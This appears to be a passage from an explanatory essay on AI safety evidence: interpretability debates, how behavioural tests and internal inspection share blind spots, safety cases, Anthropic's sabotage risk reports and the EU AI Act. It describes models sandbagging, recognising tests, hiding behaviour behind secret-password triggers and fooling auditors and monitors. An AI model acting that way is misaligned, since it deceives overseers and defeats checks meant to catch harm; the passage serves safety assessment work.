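One commenter on the announcement thought this kind of planning would have ruled out some of the most important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans likely to work within ten years would have badly constrained them. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about a decade, and gives extra weight to the next two to five years in case very advanced AI arrives by then.

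In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on sparse models, gives his personal opinion in defence of the older ambition. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the resulting picture may be wrong. A debugger lets the programmer watch the program run and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao also thinks developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

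Gao proposes strict measures of progress. For example, researchers could check explanations of features by replacing each feature's real activations with those its explanation predicts, then seeing whether the model performs as well as before. If an explanation leaves out an important condition, performance should drop. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks they might produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and learn from it how to build larger interpretable models.

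One commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than any person could hold in mind. Studying only the relevant part of the model for each question would not help, because a fully reliable answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes that answer. Researchers could settle for answers that are probably right, but then the ambitious approach starts to resemble the pragmatic one. Another commenter thinks the two approaches would still differ. If developers keep selecting models that look good on an interpretability tool, they may select models that the tool misreads, and a deeper understanding might make that less likely.

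The two camps disagree less about what to do than the titles of their papers suggest, since DeepMind's team calls ambitious work one reasonable bet among several. Researchers could show by inspection alone that a behaviour is absent only if they understood the model almost fully. They are still far from that by Gao's own measures, so companies releasing models today have to rely on combinations of imperfect checks.

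### Combining imperfect checks

As with Amodei's independent check, the value of a second method depends on whether it misses the same faults as the first. If behavioural tests miss 20 percent of faults and internal inspection misses 30 percent, both miss 6 percent when their errors are independent and up to 20 percent when their errors overlap. If inspection catches every fault that the tests miss, the figure is zero.

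The two checks can miss the same faults even if neither influences the other, because some faults are hard to find by any method. In this invented example, the checks are independent within each group:

| Faults | Share of all faults | Missed by tests | Missed by inspection | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 80% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Hard to find | 20% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 30% | 15% |

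The overall miss rates are the same as before, but 15 percent of faults now escape both checks instead of 6 percent. Adding more checks of the same kinds would help mainly with the easy faults. Six independent checks that each miss 30 percent of faults would together catch 99.93 percent, which is above Nanda's standard of 99.9 percent. But if 1 percent of faults are invisible to all six, together they can catch at most 99 percent.

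The errors are more likely to be independent if the checks fail for different reasons. A test may miss a fault because the model recognises the test, while a probe that detects the same fault in the activations may not depend on the model's written output. But the two often share a weakness, because most interpretability tools read activations, which exist only while the model is processing an input. If a secret password triggers the harmful behaviour and nobody has typed it, the behaviour may not appear in either the answers or the activations. Developers can also create shared weaknesses, for instance by training a probe on the test scenarios or by having the same AI agent judge both kinds of evidence.

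Experiments so far give mixed evidence. In Sonnet 4.5, changing the internals revealed harmful actions that ordinary tests had missed. In AISI's sandbagging game, probes indicated deception in a model whose transcripts showed little sign of it, but they also wrongly flagged honest models. Both kinds of tool worked poorly on the AuditBench models trained most strongly against confessing, as the table shows for the hard group.

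Researchers could measure the overlap directly by planting many faults, running the tests, and then applying inspection only to the faults the tests missed. This takes many models. Out of 100 planted faults, the tests in the example would miss about 20. If inspection then missed 6 of those 20, its true miss rate on such faults could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent, so the combined miss rate could be between 2 and 11 percent. The estimate would also apply only to faults like the planted ones.

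Combining checks can also produce more false alarms. If one check wrongly flags 5 percent of sound models and another wrongly flags 10 percent, and their errors are independent, a developer who investigates every alarm will investigate about 14.5 percent of sound models.

### Arguing that a model is safe enough

Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In several safety-critical industries, companies justify such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" means that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, so the developer does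 not have to prove that harm is impossible.

A safety case starts from a main claim, such as "this model will not sabotage the company's research", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence others can examine. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer might use, three of which need quite different evidence.

The developer may argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. The evidence for this is mostly behavioural tests in which skilled people have tried hard to bring out the relevant ability. The main weakness of the argument is that the model may be underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging. The developer might therefore add results from briefly training the model on correct answers, which exposed the sandbagging models in AISI's game.

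Alternatively, the developer may argue that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm, which doesn't require showing that the model lacks bad intentions. One group can have the model attempt sabotage while another tries to catch it, and the share of attempts caught is evidence of how well the safeguards work. A probe suits this argument because the developer can measure how many attempts it detects. The result still depends on whether the people who design the attempts are as inventive as the model would be.

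The hardest argument to make is that a model could cause the harm but would not try to. The developer must show that the harmful tendency is absent, including in situations that no test has covered. Tests and inspections of the model's internals both support this claim when they find no such tendency, but how much they support it together depends on how often both would miss the same problem, which is usually unknown.

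Anthropic combined these arguments in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals, and it cited alignment audits, internal monitoring and security controls as protection. It also judged that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate this evidence. Much of the case depends on this judgement, because a model that could fool the auditors might also fool the monitors. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Giving a verdict in words may be more honest than making up a probability, but readers cannot tell from it how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

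The system card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already rated as very low. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is reasonable evidence that the risk has not grown, but the comparison will not reveal a fault that both models share and Anthropic's methods cannot detect.

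*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism of an earlier card. It praises Anthropic for being thorough and open about the limits of its assessment, but finds that some reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings call into question. The paper argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

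### Evidence that the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes any model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The article does not mention interpretability. A regulator could argue that state-of-the-art tools include it once the methods are reliable enough, but Nanda's and Gao's accounts of the field suggest that the argument would be hard to win today.

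The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to the subject. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This requirement is about understanding particular results and does not oblige anyone to examine the model's internals for hidden behaviour.

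A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations. The code's examples include question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, all of which a company can do with behavioural tests alone. Signatories must also justify their conclusion that a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and this justification resembles a safety case.

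In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the European code and California's law on frontier AI. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires.
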